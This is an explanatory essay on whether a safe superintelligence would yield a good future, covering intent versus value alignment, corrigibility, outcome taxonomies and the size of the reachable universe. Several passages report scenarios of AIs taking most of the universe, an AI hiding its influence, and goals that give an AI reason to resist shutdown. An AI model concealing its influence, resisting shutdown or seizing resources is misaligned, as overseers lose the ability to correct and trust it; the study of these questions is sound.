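# Whether a safe superintelligence would produce a good future, and what would be done with the reachable universe

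## What making a superintelligence safe leaves undecided

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in every field of thought. Much of the research on the risks of building one aims to make it safe, which here means that it does not seize power, and does not deceive or harm people against the wishes of those it answers to. Success would prevent one way the future could go badly, but it would not determine what the AI, or the people it obeys, do with the resources they can reach, which could eventually include the matter and energy of other stars and galaxies.

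Safety leaves the most undecided when a superintelligence is also unconstrained, meaning that no rule or outside power forces it to use the available resources in a particular way. It might look after a small, contented population on Earth and leave the rest of the universe alone, or it might fill thousands of galaxies with new minds. Both could be safe in the sense above, but people with different moral views would disagree enormously about which is better.

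A smaller version of the same gap exists in today's AI systems. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) distinguish "negative" alignment, keeping AI systems away from harm, from "positive" alignment, making them support human flourishing. They picture an AI's possible behaviour as a landscape with a pit for each kind of failure. Safety training pushes the system away from the pits and leaves it somewhere in a broad middle region that they call "not-unsafe", where nothing draws it towards any particular good. They compare this to twentieth-century psychology, in which researchers became skilled at diagnosing illness but found that their measures of illness could not determine what a good life is. They have chat assistants and software agents in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a superintelligence.

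### Two meanings of alignment

"Alignment" usually means making an AI's aims fit those of people, but the word covers two properties, and an AI can have either without the other. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives the common description, that AI systems should act "in accordance with human intentions or values". An AI that fits the intentions of its operators, the people or organisations whose instructions it follows, does what they ask. An AI that fits the right values aims for good outcomes, and might refuse an operator who wanted something bad.

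*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x risk* quotes the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of alignment, by which an AI, A, is aligned with a human, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition covers only intentions, so an AI that works faithfully for a cruel operator is aligned. The post also reproduces a finer list by the philosopher Iason Gabriel of what an AI might follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences that the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences that the person would have if rational and informed, the person's objective interests, or values. If a smoker tells an AI to order cigarettes, an AI that follows instructions orders them, one that serves informed preferences may first ask whether the smoker still wants to quit, and one that serves objective interests may decline.

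Several writers on AI risk think that the first kind of alignment is enough to aim for, at least to begin with. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that people could solve the problem with superintelligences that never share human values, if people controlled the systems and got the work they wanted from them. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he prefers this target because it tolerates more error. When an AI pursues long-term aims of its own extremely hard, even a minor flaw in those aims can do great damage. An AI that follows instructions in safe ways can have odder motives and still be usable. *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment* reaches a similar view by arguing that an approximate grasp of what somebody wants seems good enough for an AI whose goal is to serve that person, but not for one that is meant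 to act on values directly.

If they are right, the kind of alignment that is easier to achieve also determines less about the long-run future, because it leaves the operators to choose which goals to pursue.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The models should follow a chain of command in which OpenAI's instructions outrank those of developers and users. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, the company would be ruling on morality across a very broad range of questions.

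In January 2026, Anthropic published a description of the character it intends its Claude models to have, which considers a range from fully corrigible to fully autonomous AI. A fully corrigible AI always submits to correction and control, though it may voice disagreement. A fully autonomous AI acts on its own values and judgement, even when that means resisting human oversight. Anthropic considers both extremes dangerous, because good behaviour would depend entirely on the people in charge in the first case and on the AI's own values and judgement, with no human check, in the second. It wants Claude to be closer to the corrigible end than would ultimately be ideal, but free to decline work that Claude finds morally abhorrent.

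The researcher Max Harms proposes training an AI to defer to human control as its sole objective, with no moral values at all, as Robert Wiblin summarises it after an interview. A goal such as "make the world good" gives an AI a reason to resist shutdown whenever it thinks it could do more good by staying on, and Harms wants to remove that reason. Such an AI would have no view of its own about what to do with a galaxy.

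### Two readings of "safe but unconstrained"

The question of what a safe, unconstrained superintelligence would do therefore has two readings, and each needs its own answer.

On one reading of "safe", the AI does whatever its operators ask. The outcome then depends on who the operators are, how many there are, what they want, and whether they think hard before they ask. *Intent alignment without moral alignment* warns that such an AI could let its operators choose the values that determine how the world goes indefinitely, and that this should frighten people whoever the operators are.

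On the other reading, the AI is well behaved and free to follow its own judgement, because the people it answers to have left the decision to it. The outcome depends on the AI's values and on how well they guide it in choices that nobody has faced before. Surveys of what people want are weak evidence of what this AI would do, just as tests of an AI's moral views are weak evidence of what an obedient AI would do.

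The two cases can turn into each other. An operator could tell an obedient superintelligence to work out what would be best and do it, which would leave the choice to the AI. A superintelligence free to act on its own judgement could decide that the choice belongs to people and give it back to them.

People now argue publicly about both possibilities. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive,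 Dario Amodei, responded the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will and said that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". This dispute is about who should decide, but even if humans kept every decision, they would still have to find a good use for the resources and could fail to find one.

### Whether there is a right answer

Talk of "good values" raises an old philosophical dispute between moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts independent of what anyone wants, and antirealists, who deny this.

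Moral realism gives one reason for hope about an AI that is free to act on its own judgment. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AIs will come to agree on them. The paper does not claim certainty, because nobody has settled what those truths are or how a human or an AI would discover them. Even an AI that knew the moral truth might not act on it. An obedient superintelligence, for example, might know which use of a galaxy was best and still do whatever its operators preferred.

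Antirealists can ask most of the same questions in other words. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an antirealist can speak of the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. But two people might reflect ideally and still disagree, and then the same future could be excellent by one person's standards and poor by the other's. Any numerical measure of a future's value therefore depends on some moral view, whether or not one such view is correct.

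### A scale for comparing futures

Claims such as "this future is ten times better than that one" mean little without a unit. *No Easy Eutopia*, which MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote for the research organisation Forethought, defines one using gambles. Extinction, in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place, has value 0. A best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity, has value 1. Any other future has value *p* if it is exactly as good as a gamble with chance *p* of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Futures worse than extinction have negative values.

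If someone thinks a particular peaceful and prosperous world, guaranteed, would be exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction, they value that world at 0.5. Valuing it at 0.1 means thinking it only as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance that everyone dies. That is a startling claim about a happy world, and Forethought concedes that low scores for such worlds are not intuitively obvious. A reader who, after reflection, would refuse that gamble on moral grounds is in effect valuing the world above 0.1.

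The method works only for moral views that meet four conditions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made the basis of expected utility theory:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in value, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
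- Independence: mixing the same third possibility, with the same chance, into two prospects does not change which of them is better.

A view on which some futures cannot be compared fails completeness, so the scale cannot represent it. Views that forbid certain acts whatever their results can still fit the scale, since a person may rank outcomes by how good they are without believing that one must always bring about the best.

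### Survival and what comes after it

With the scale in place, MacAskill splits the value of the future into two parts. *S*, for surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *F*, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future given survival. Their product approximates the expected value of the whole:

expected value of the future ≈ *S* × *F*

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) derives the formula by writing the expected value of the future as the chance of survival times the value given survival, plus the chance of non-survival times the value given non-survival. The value given non-survival is close to zero by definition, so the second product can be ignored. Humanity must also survive later centuries, but the derivation assumes that nobody today can change the odds of that. Those odds therefore scale the value of every option equally and do not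 affect comparisons.

"Survival" has a technical meaning here: a future counts as non-survival if something happens by 2100 that practically guarantees a value within 0.1 percentage points of zero. The margin matters because a world controlled by a hostile AI would probably not be worth exactly nothing, so under a strict zero, most present work against AI takeover would count as raising *F*. The margin makes that work count mainly as raising *S*, along with making a superintelligence safe. Whether the superintelligence's operators, or the AI itself, then do anything worthwhile affects *F*.

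MacAskill gives an example with figures close to his own beliefs. He assumes an 80% chance that humanity survives and a future that, given survival, achieves 10% of what is possible, for an expected value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Guaranteeing the best feasible future if humanity survives would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising the value achieved given survival from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

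The ratio depends heavily on the inputs, as three further pairs from Forethought show.

| Chance of survival (*S*) | Value given survival (*F*) | Cost of non-survival | Cost of shortfall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

The shortfall is the larger loss whenever *S* is greater than *F*. Someone who thought that survivors would almost always do well, and put *F* at 0.9 and *S* at 0.8, would find that non-survival was the larger loss, at 0.18 compared with 0.08 for shortfall. The comparison therefore depends mostly on whether *F* is low. The main reason to think it is low is that a single moral mistake might remove most of the value of an otherwise happy world.

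Forethought adds a consideration that makes survival work look even less valuable. In an invented example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are still 10% and 20%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one. The expected value of the future they saved is therefore 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% average. The size of this effect depends on how strongly danger and bad management are correlated.

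A large problem may not be worth working on if effort makes little difference to it. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his position, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. Forethought gives several reasons for pessimism. Most people badly want not to die, and by the US government's usual valuation of a life, Americans would pay over a trillion dollars to make a catastrophe that killed them all a tenth of a percentage point less likely. There is no comparable demand for putting distant galaxies to their best use. A single company can pay for safety research, whereas rules for space or for the treatment of AIs need laws and often treaties. Superintelligence may also arrive before a young field has produced anything useful. But hardly anyone has tried, and early work on a neglected problem sometimes achieves a lot.

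MacAskill's figures show how much easier survival work would have to be than work on the quality of the future to be the better use of money. Suppose a given budget could cut the risk of non-survival by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. With *F* at 10%, the gain is 0.002. The same budget spent on the quality of the future would have to raise *F* to 10.25% to match that.

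## Futures that could follow a safe superintelligence

*F*, the expected value of the future given survival, is an average over very different futures. Several writers have sorted these futures into classes, but they use different measures, such as the size of civilisation or the share of its potential that it achieves. The same future can therefore rank high in one scheme and near the bottom of another.

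### Catastrophes that leave everyone alive

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes. He defined an existential catastrophe as one that causes the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or permanently and drastically reduces its potential for a good future. The classes are based on technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum achievable.

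- Extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches it.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches it, but in a way that achieves only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can later put right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches it with good prospects, and later events ruin them for good.

People could live through permanent stagnation or a flawed realisation without noticing anything wrong. Suppose a popular world government decides medicine and machines are good enough, bans further research, and keeps the ban for as long as Earth is habitable. Everyone is healthy and nobody objects, but humanity has stagnated permanently. Or suppose people reach technological maturity, settle into pleasant lives on one planet, and have their machines cover the galaxy with monuments that no one will ever visit.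 This is a flawed realisation if the monuments are worthless, the same resources could have supported something far better, and nobody can reverse the choice.

Bostrom's flawed realisations include civilisations that use mature technology badly from the start and others that begin well but are bound to decay. Both are more relevant here than stagnation, because a safe superintelligence would presumably bring technological maturity quickly unless its operators told it not to.

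He measures the gap between what a civilisation achieves and what it could have achieved. Its members' contentment counts only to the extent that contentment makes a future valuable.

### The size of civilisation

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) describe four kinds of trajectory that civilisation could follow. On a status quo trajectory, it continues in roughly its current form. On a catastrophe trajectory, it suffers serious harm, perhaps losing agriculture or industry. On a technological transformation trajectory, technology fundamentally changes its course. On an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond Earth into the accessible parts of the cosmos. They doubt that the status quo can last, and expect civilisation either to end in catastrophe or to expand dramatically.

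The vertical axis of the graphs is deliberately unlabelled. Someone who cares about total welfare would plot a different quantity from someone who cares about average welfare or the worst off, so the same history could rise on one graph and stay flat on another. For people who give suffering much more weight than happiness, the curve could even fall as the population grows.

Technology could transform civilisation without taking it into space. People who copied their minds into computers, for example, might experience thousands of years in a few calendar years. But Earth has limited matter and sunlight, and a civilisation that never left would die out when the Sun made the planet uninhabitable, at about the same time as one that technology had not transformed. Baum and colleagues therefore expect the largest and longest-lasting civilisations to come from settling space.

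They also compare civilisations that start expanding at different times. If growth stops at a fixed size, a late starter eventually reaches the same size as an early one. If growth stops at a fixed date, perhaps because the expansion of the universe has carried the remaining galaxies out of reach, the late starter stays smaller.

One definition of "human civilisation" covers any civilisation that traces back to the present human population, including one led by machines that people built. Under this definition, galaxies run by AIs would count towards the size of human civilisation even if humans had no say in how they were run.

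### Who holds power

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* presents twelve scenarios, which Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on risks from advanced technology. Some, such as the one in which AIs get rid of humanity, plainly involve an unsafe AI. Others involve no superintelligence at all. Five could follow a safe one:

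- Libertarian utopia: humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live side by side, and property rights keep the peace.
- Benevolent dictator: everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve.
- Protector god: a nearly all-powerful AI makes people happier while preserving their feeling that they control their own destiny. It hides so well that many doubt it exists.
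- Gatekeeper: a superintelligence interferes as little as it can while preventing anyone from building another, which halts technological progress for ever.
- Enslaved god: humans confine a superintelligence and use the technology and wealth it produces for good or ill.

The protector god may not belong on this list, because an AI that conceals its own influence is safe only if the people it answers to want it to do so. The gatekeeper would cause Bostrom's permanent stagnation, even though its subjects have robots to help them and may live very comfortably. Whether an enslaved god leads to a good future depends entirely on its operators.

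Tegmark's scenarios differ mainly in who holds power and how people live under it. They do not form a ranking, and their labels do not specify the size of the future, since a benevolent dictator could govern one planet or a billion.

### From strong utopia to strong dystopia

In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, sorted futures into seven bins by value. They compared each future with the reachable universe, which is all the matter and energy that spacecraft from Earth could ever get to, minus whatever advanced aliens already defend.

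The right-hand column below gives Soares's estimates for the case where humans never build superintelligence and no aliens conquer humanity. The percentages are rounded from the odds he gave.

| Bin | What qualifies | Soares's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the potential value | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Below 95%, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid human civilisations, whose members have more fulfilling lives and suffer fewer pointless misfortunes | 68% |
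| Pretty good | Worse than weak utopia, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious meh | Worse than pretty good, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
| Unconscious meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
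| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | About 0% |

These estimates assume that some people are always free to leave and try new ways of organising society when the old ones fail. Without that freedom, Soares sees a large chance that humanity would get stuck in a bad state.

Soares also thinks that humans without superintelligence would probably lose control of their future. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens would overpower them, 30% that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and 20% that humans would keep control. Multiplying that 20% by the 14% in the table gives humans roughly a 3% chance of building a strong utopia themselves. The 68% for weak utopia may include much worse futures, because that bin begins just below 95% of the potential value and may extend down to a tiny fraction of it. His default guess is that giving up superintelligence would make the future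 orders of magnitude worse than using a fully aligned one.

Soares expects that a universe controlled by a randomly chosen alien species would be much better than an empty one, but probably far worse than what unaided humans would make of it. One reason is that he puts the odds at two or three to one against many advanced species being sentient (having any experiences at all). He expects a misaligned AI to produce a nearly worthless universe.

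His most hopeful case is humans assisted by superintelligence, which he defines as one where people have solved every problem of aiming the AI at what they would ideally want. A superb future then follows almost by definition, as one reader objected at the time. A superintelligence that faithfully served short-sighted operators would be safe but would not fit this definition, so the case is weak evidence about how good a future a merely safe superintelligence would produce.

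All these numbers are Soares's personal judgements. He calls them rough and off the cuff, and says that they did not come from a quantitative model and that he might change them after a few more minutes of thought. Other people could reasonably rank the possible controllers of the universe differently.

### Two comfortable futures

Forethought describes a world it calls common-sense utopia, which many people would accept as a happy ending. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy, and they can live on Earth or beyond it. They can do almost anything that does not harm others, and can join a wide range of groups and cultures. Nobody suffers unnecessarily. Science and technology advance without endangering the world, and bargaining has replaced war. People have reversed the destruction of the environment, making Earth a natural paradise. Animals and non-biological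 beings suffer very little.

"Easygoing liberalism" is Forethought's name for the view that what matters is essentially that people get to live the lives they want. On that view, common-sense utopia is at least a mostly-great future, meaning one with more than half the value of a best feasible future.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, describes a future that could feel just as pleasant, which he calls permanent disempowerment. AIs take almost all of the reachable universe and leave humanity a sliver, where people live as well as its resources allow. He puts the chance that humanity gets a significant share of the universe at perhaps 2%, extinction at 20%, and outcomes that badly warp human life at 1%. That leaves about three-quarters for permanent disempowerment.

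Nesov expects people to live well in this future because caring for them would take so few of the AIs' resources. A mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour, so it would have no reason to mistreat people the way farmers mistreat animals to get something from them. Once it was far stronger than humanity, it could keep people safe and happy with only a fraction of the resources it had already set aside for them. It would still have to care about them slightly. Nesov compares this to the way most people would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources.

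Critics of this argument cite an analogy from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. For a superintelligence that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy, leaving enough light for Earth would be like a billionaire giving away a couple of dollars, but billionaires do not give a couple of dollars to everyone who wants them. Nesov replies that humanity as a whole is a much more noticeable cause than any individual. He concedes that the small size of the sacrifice is not enough if the AIs do not care at all.

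Even if he is right, people would lose a great deal. Thinking takes matter and energy, so with humanity's small share of resources, no human mind could grow to match the strongest AIs. That small share would also limit how long people and their civilisations could last in the very distant future, when resources everywhere begin to run out.

Nesov also considers that people might voluntarily give up control to their own AIs. A safe AI could then end up holding nearly everything, though an AI that seized the universe would not be safe in the sense used here.

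### How the schemes grade them

People might lead identical lives in a common-sense utopia and under permanent disempowerment. The rest of the universe is mostly unused in a common-sense utopia, while AIs control it under permanent disempowerment. The grade for permanent disempowerment therefore depends on what the AIs do with their share.

The table is based on the assumptions that both worlds are permanent, that common-sense utopia never grows, and that doubling the number of equally good lives doubles their total value.

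| Scheme | Baseline | Common-sense utopia | Disempowerment, AIs' share worthless | Disempowerment, AIs' share full of good lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's catastrophes | What mature technology could achieve | Flawed realisation | Flawed realisation | Possibly no catastrophe |
| Trajectories | Civilisation today | Technological transformation | Astronomical | Astronomical |
| Soares and Bensinger's bins | Full use of the reachable universe | Conscious meh | Conscious meh | Pretty good or better |
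| Share of a best feasible future | The best that could realistically happen | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Possibly high |

Common-sense utopia, with a hundred billion happy people, would have about twelve times the present population, so it looks like a great success compared with today. But if the reachable universe could support a billion societies of that size, this utopia would achieve only a billionth of what was possible.

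A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that such tiny fractions can mislead by making a future sound barren or hollow. Our world without any harm or pain might also achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

Among these trajectories, permanent disempowerment counts as an astronomical success even if the AIs create nothing of value in their galaxies, because the class depends only on how far a civilisation descended from ours has spread. Plotting welfare instead of size would avoid this odd result, but it would first require deciding whose welfare counts and how to add it up.

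The grades also change for someone who rejects the assumption about numbers. An easygoing liberal could rate both worlds as mostly great, provided that people under the AIs were really free to live as they wished. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would prefer common-sense utopia even if every life in the two worlds were the same. Of these schemes, only Tegmark's twelve scenarios treat self-government as a central difference. Common-sense utopia could resemble his libertarian utopia, while permanent disempowerment is closer to his benevolent dictator. If people came to resent their disempowerment, their world would be closer to his "zookeeper" scenario, in which an all-powerful AI keeps some humans who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

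## How much of the universe can be reached and used

Common-sense utopia is graded low because it is compared with the reachable universe, so the grade depends on how big the reachable universe is. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated this size from the standard model of cosmology and found that most of the galaxies we can see are permanently out of reach because space is expanding.

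### Why expansion sets a limit

The space between galaxies is stretching, so a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Gravity holds planets, galaxies and groups of galaxies together against this stretching. The Milky Way will stay with the 54 other members of its Local Group while everything outside the group drifts away. The expansion is speeding up, which cosmologists attribute to "dark energy", whose nature nobody knows. In the long run, distances between groups will double about every 12 billion years.

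Anything heading for a distant galaxy therefore has to cross a distance that keeps growing. On a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance, a light signal crosses one light year this year, but once distances in space have doubled, it will cross only half a light year of the map each year. If distances already doubled every 12 billion years, the signal would cover about 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, then 2.2 billion, and so on. It would never get past 17.3 billion light years on the map, however long it travelled.

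The expansion has not quite settled into that pattern yet. Ord's full calculation allows for this and adds up the same shrinking steps:

farthest point on the map = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*) ≈ 16.5 billion light years

Here *c* is the speed of light, *a*(*t*) is the factor by which distances will have grown between today and time *t*, and the sum runs from today into the infinite future.

About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Forethought uses figures of 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars. These galaxies make up less than 5% of those in the observable universe, whose edge is 46.4 billion light years away. Astronomers can see the rest only because their light set out long ago. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) gives almost the same limit, 16.7 billion light years. Measured at the universe's present size, light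 can travel 62.9 billion light years between the Big Bang and the infinite future, and it has already covered 46.2 billion of them.

These are upper limits, because they assume travel at the speed of light. A craft travelling at a constant fraction of light speed would cover that fraction of the distance, and the volume within reach shrinks with the cube of the distance. A craft at half the speed of light could therefore reach an eighth of the galaxies, and one at a tenth of the speed of light could reach a thousandth. Even light would need 30 billion years to reach the nearer half of these galaxies. After about 150 billion years, the gaps between groups of galaxies will be too wide for light to cross, and settlers in different groups will no longer be able to communicate.

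All of this assumes that the density of dark energy stays constant. Cosmologists describe the alternatives using *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if the density never changes. When Ord wrote, measurements put *w* within about 10% of −1. For values between −1 and −1/3, the expansion would still accelerate, and only a finite number of galaxies would ever be within reach. Below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so a civilisation might have much less time. Above −1/3, there would be no limit on how far a civilisation could travel, although most matter may decay before anyone could reach it.

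### Taking Mercury apart to launch probes

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out what it would take to send spacecraft to every reachable galaxy. It allows only technology compatible with known physics, and assumes that people will eventually be able to copy anything in nature and automate any task that can be done. Superintelligence would make the assumption about automation easier to accept.

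The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into orbit around the Sun, where it is made into thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto power stations. Those stations beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that it takes five years to turn rock into working collectors, that a third of the captured sunlight becomes usable energy, and that only a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material off the planet. Each batch of collectors provides the energy to build a larger one, so the growth is exponential. Dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of its mass is removed in the last four. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures most of the Sun's output.

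Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and many other things from whatever it finds on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the replicator has a mass of 30 grams. They point out that an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the mass of a replicator that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980.

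Magnetic guns or lasers near the Sun would accelerate the probes, which would then need fuel only to slow down at their destination. That fuel would still make up nearly all of a probe's mass, because each extra bit of speed multiplies the amount needed to stop. A fission rocket that could stop a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light would have a mass of about 31 tonnes. Stopping the same payload from 80% of light speed would take a rocket with about a million times that mass, so the faster probes use better fuels.

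| Launch speed | Fuel for slowing down | Mass of each probe | Galaxies reached | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The last column shows how long the whole Dyson swarm would have to power the launches. It assumes two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at 99% of light speed, where hitting a speck of dust could destroy a probe. With 500-tonne replicators, the six hours become 11,400 years, still brief compared with the journey. On arrival, a replicator would take apart a planet, build its own Dyson swarm and send probes to the other stars in its new galaxy.

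Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. If intergalactic space held ten times as many large dust particles, leaving the Local Group would be difficult, and a civilisation might be limited to 55 galaxies. They leave out shielding, which might solve the problem.

Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts are much lower than Ord's. At half the speed of light, they count 116 million reachable galaxies, while Ord's method gives 2.5 billion (an eighth of 20 billion), about twenty times as many. Most of the difference comes from how the probes travel. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes. Ord assumes that craft make up the lost speed, perhaps by stopping on the way and accelerating again, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each probe is launched once and then coasts. Their probes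 get only half as far, so they reach about an eighth of the volume. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only "bright" galaxies, of which they put 170 billion in the observable universe, while Ord uses a later estimate of 400 billion galaxies of all sizes. This accounts for most of the remaining difference, but it probably matters little for resources, since faint galaxies have few stars.

### What the stars could run

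In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support. He assumed that it contains 10¹³ stars and that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. He estimated that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so each star could power 10²⁵ simulated human minds, and the supercluster could power 10³⁸ at a time. The same figures give 10⁴⁷ minds for the 10²² stars of the reachable universe.

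These totals depend on whether a computer that did the work of a brain would have experiences. For people who doubt that it would, Bostrom gave a much lower figure of 10²³ biological humans in the supercluster, assuming ten billion around each star.

The supply of energy is also uncertain. Stars release less than 0.1% of their mass as light over their whole lives. Ord notes that matter falling into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light, so a civilisation that could exploit this would get more than fifty times as much energy from the same stars. But 98% of matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas so thinly spread between the galaxies that collecting it may be impossible.

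### The cost of delay

Every year, the boundary of the reachable universe moves inwards by about one light year on the map. The region is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, so it loses about three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year.

A civilisation could delay setting out for a long time and lose little of the reachable universe. By Ord's figures, it would lose about 0.02% after a delay of a million years, about 2% after 100 million, a fifth after a billion, and four-fifths after 10 billion.

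In absolute terms, Bostrom estimates that each century of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster prevents 10³⁸ human lives from being lived. Yet he concluded that someone who wanted to maximise the number of good lives should care far more about safety than speed, and that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

MacAskill's example shows that a small reduction in risk can outweigh a very long delay. It assumes an 80% chance of survival and that twice as many galaxies, used equally well, are worth twice as much. Cutting the risk of non-survival from 20% to 19.9% would then raise the expected value of the future by one part in 800. A delay of about 6 million years would cancel that gain. Even lowering the risk by one chance in a million would be worth a delay of about 6,000 years.

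This calculation counts only lost galaxies, not the people who would die while waiting for technology that might have saved them. Anyone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably want to go faster. Waiting can also be dangerous. If a civilisation confined to one planet runs even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction each year, and settling space would remove that risk, then the expected loss from extinction during a year's wait is thousands of times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach.

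### Waiting for a colder universe

If a civilisation mainly wanted to compute, it might have a reason to leave its resources unused for a very long time. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, start from Landauer's principle, a result in physics that sets the least energy a computer must spend to erase one bit of information:

minimum energy per bit = *k* *T* ln 2

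*T* is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A computer can avoid most of this energy use by computing in steps that can be undone, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors and clear memory.

The radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is the coldest environment available everywhere in nature, is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. As the universe expands, this radiation cools. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor about 10³⁰ times colder, and a computer could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits with each unit of energy. If Sandberg and colleagues are right, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy at that point, could power more computation than the observable universe could today. They suggest that advanced civilisations might gather matter and then "aestivate",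 lying dormant until the universe cools as some animals sleep through a hot summer, which might explain why nobody sees them.

The practical gain may be much smaller. At about a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. The universe will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years, and waiting until then to start computing would multiply the available computation by a few hundred million. Extremely cold computers would also be very slow. In the most extreme case that Sandberg and colleagues consider, the computer needs 100 quadrillion years after each erasure to get rid of the heat.

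Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that waste heat does not have to go into the sky. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, out of a computer's memory, and any system with room for more disorder can absorb it. For example, heat flowing from a hot object to a cool one can drive an engine that clears the memory and moves the disorder into the cool object. This works until the two objects reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends only on how much more disorder the objects could absorb, not on the temperature of the sky.

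The universe today is full of such temperature differences, so a civilisation can use them now without giving up anything later, as long as it does not release the disorder into the still-warm background radiation. Waiting becomes worthwhile only once it has taken control of all the matter it can and evened out all the differences within it. The reply by Bennett and colleagues therefore removes most of the reason to leave resources idle, and Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised the original argument fairly. They do not claim to have settled what happens in the very distant future, when the background radiation becomes too thin for their simple model.

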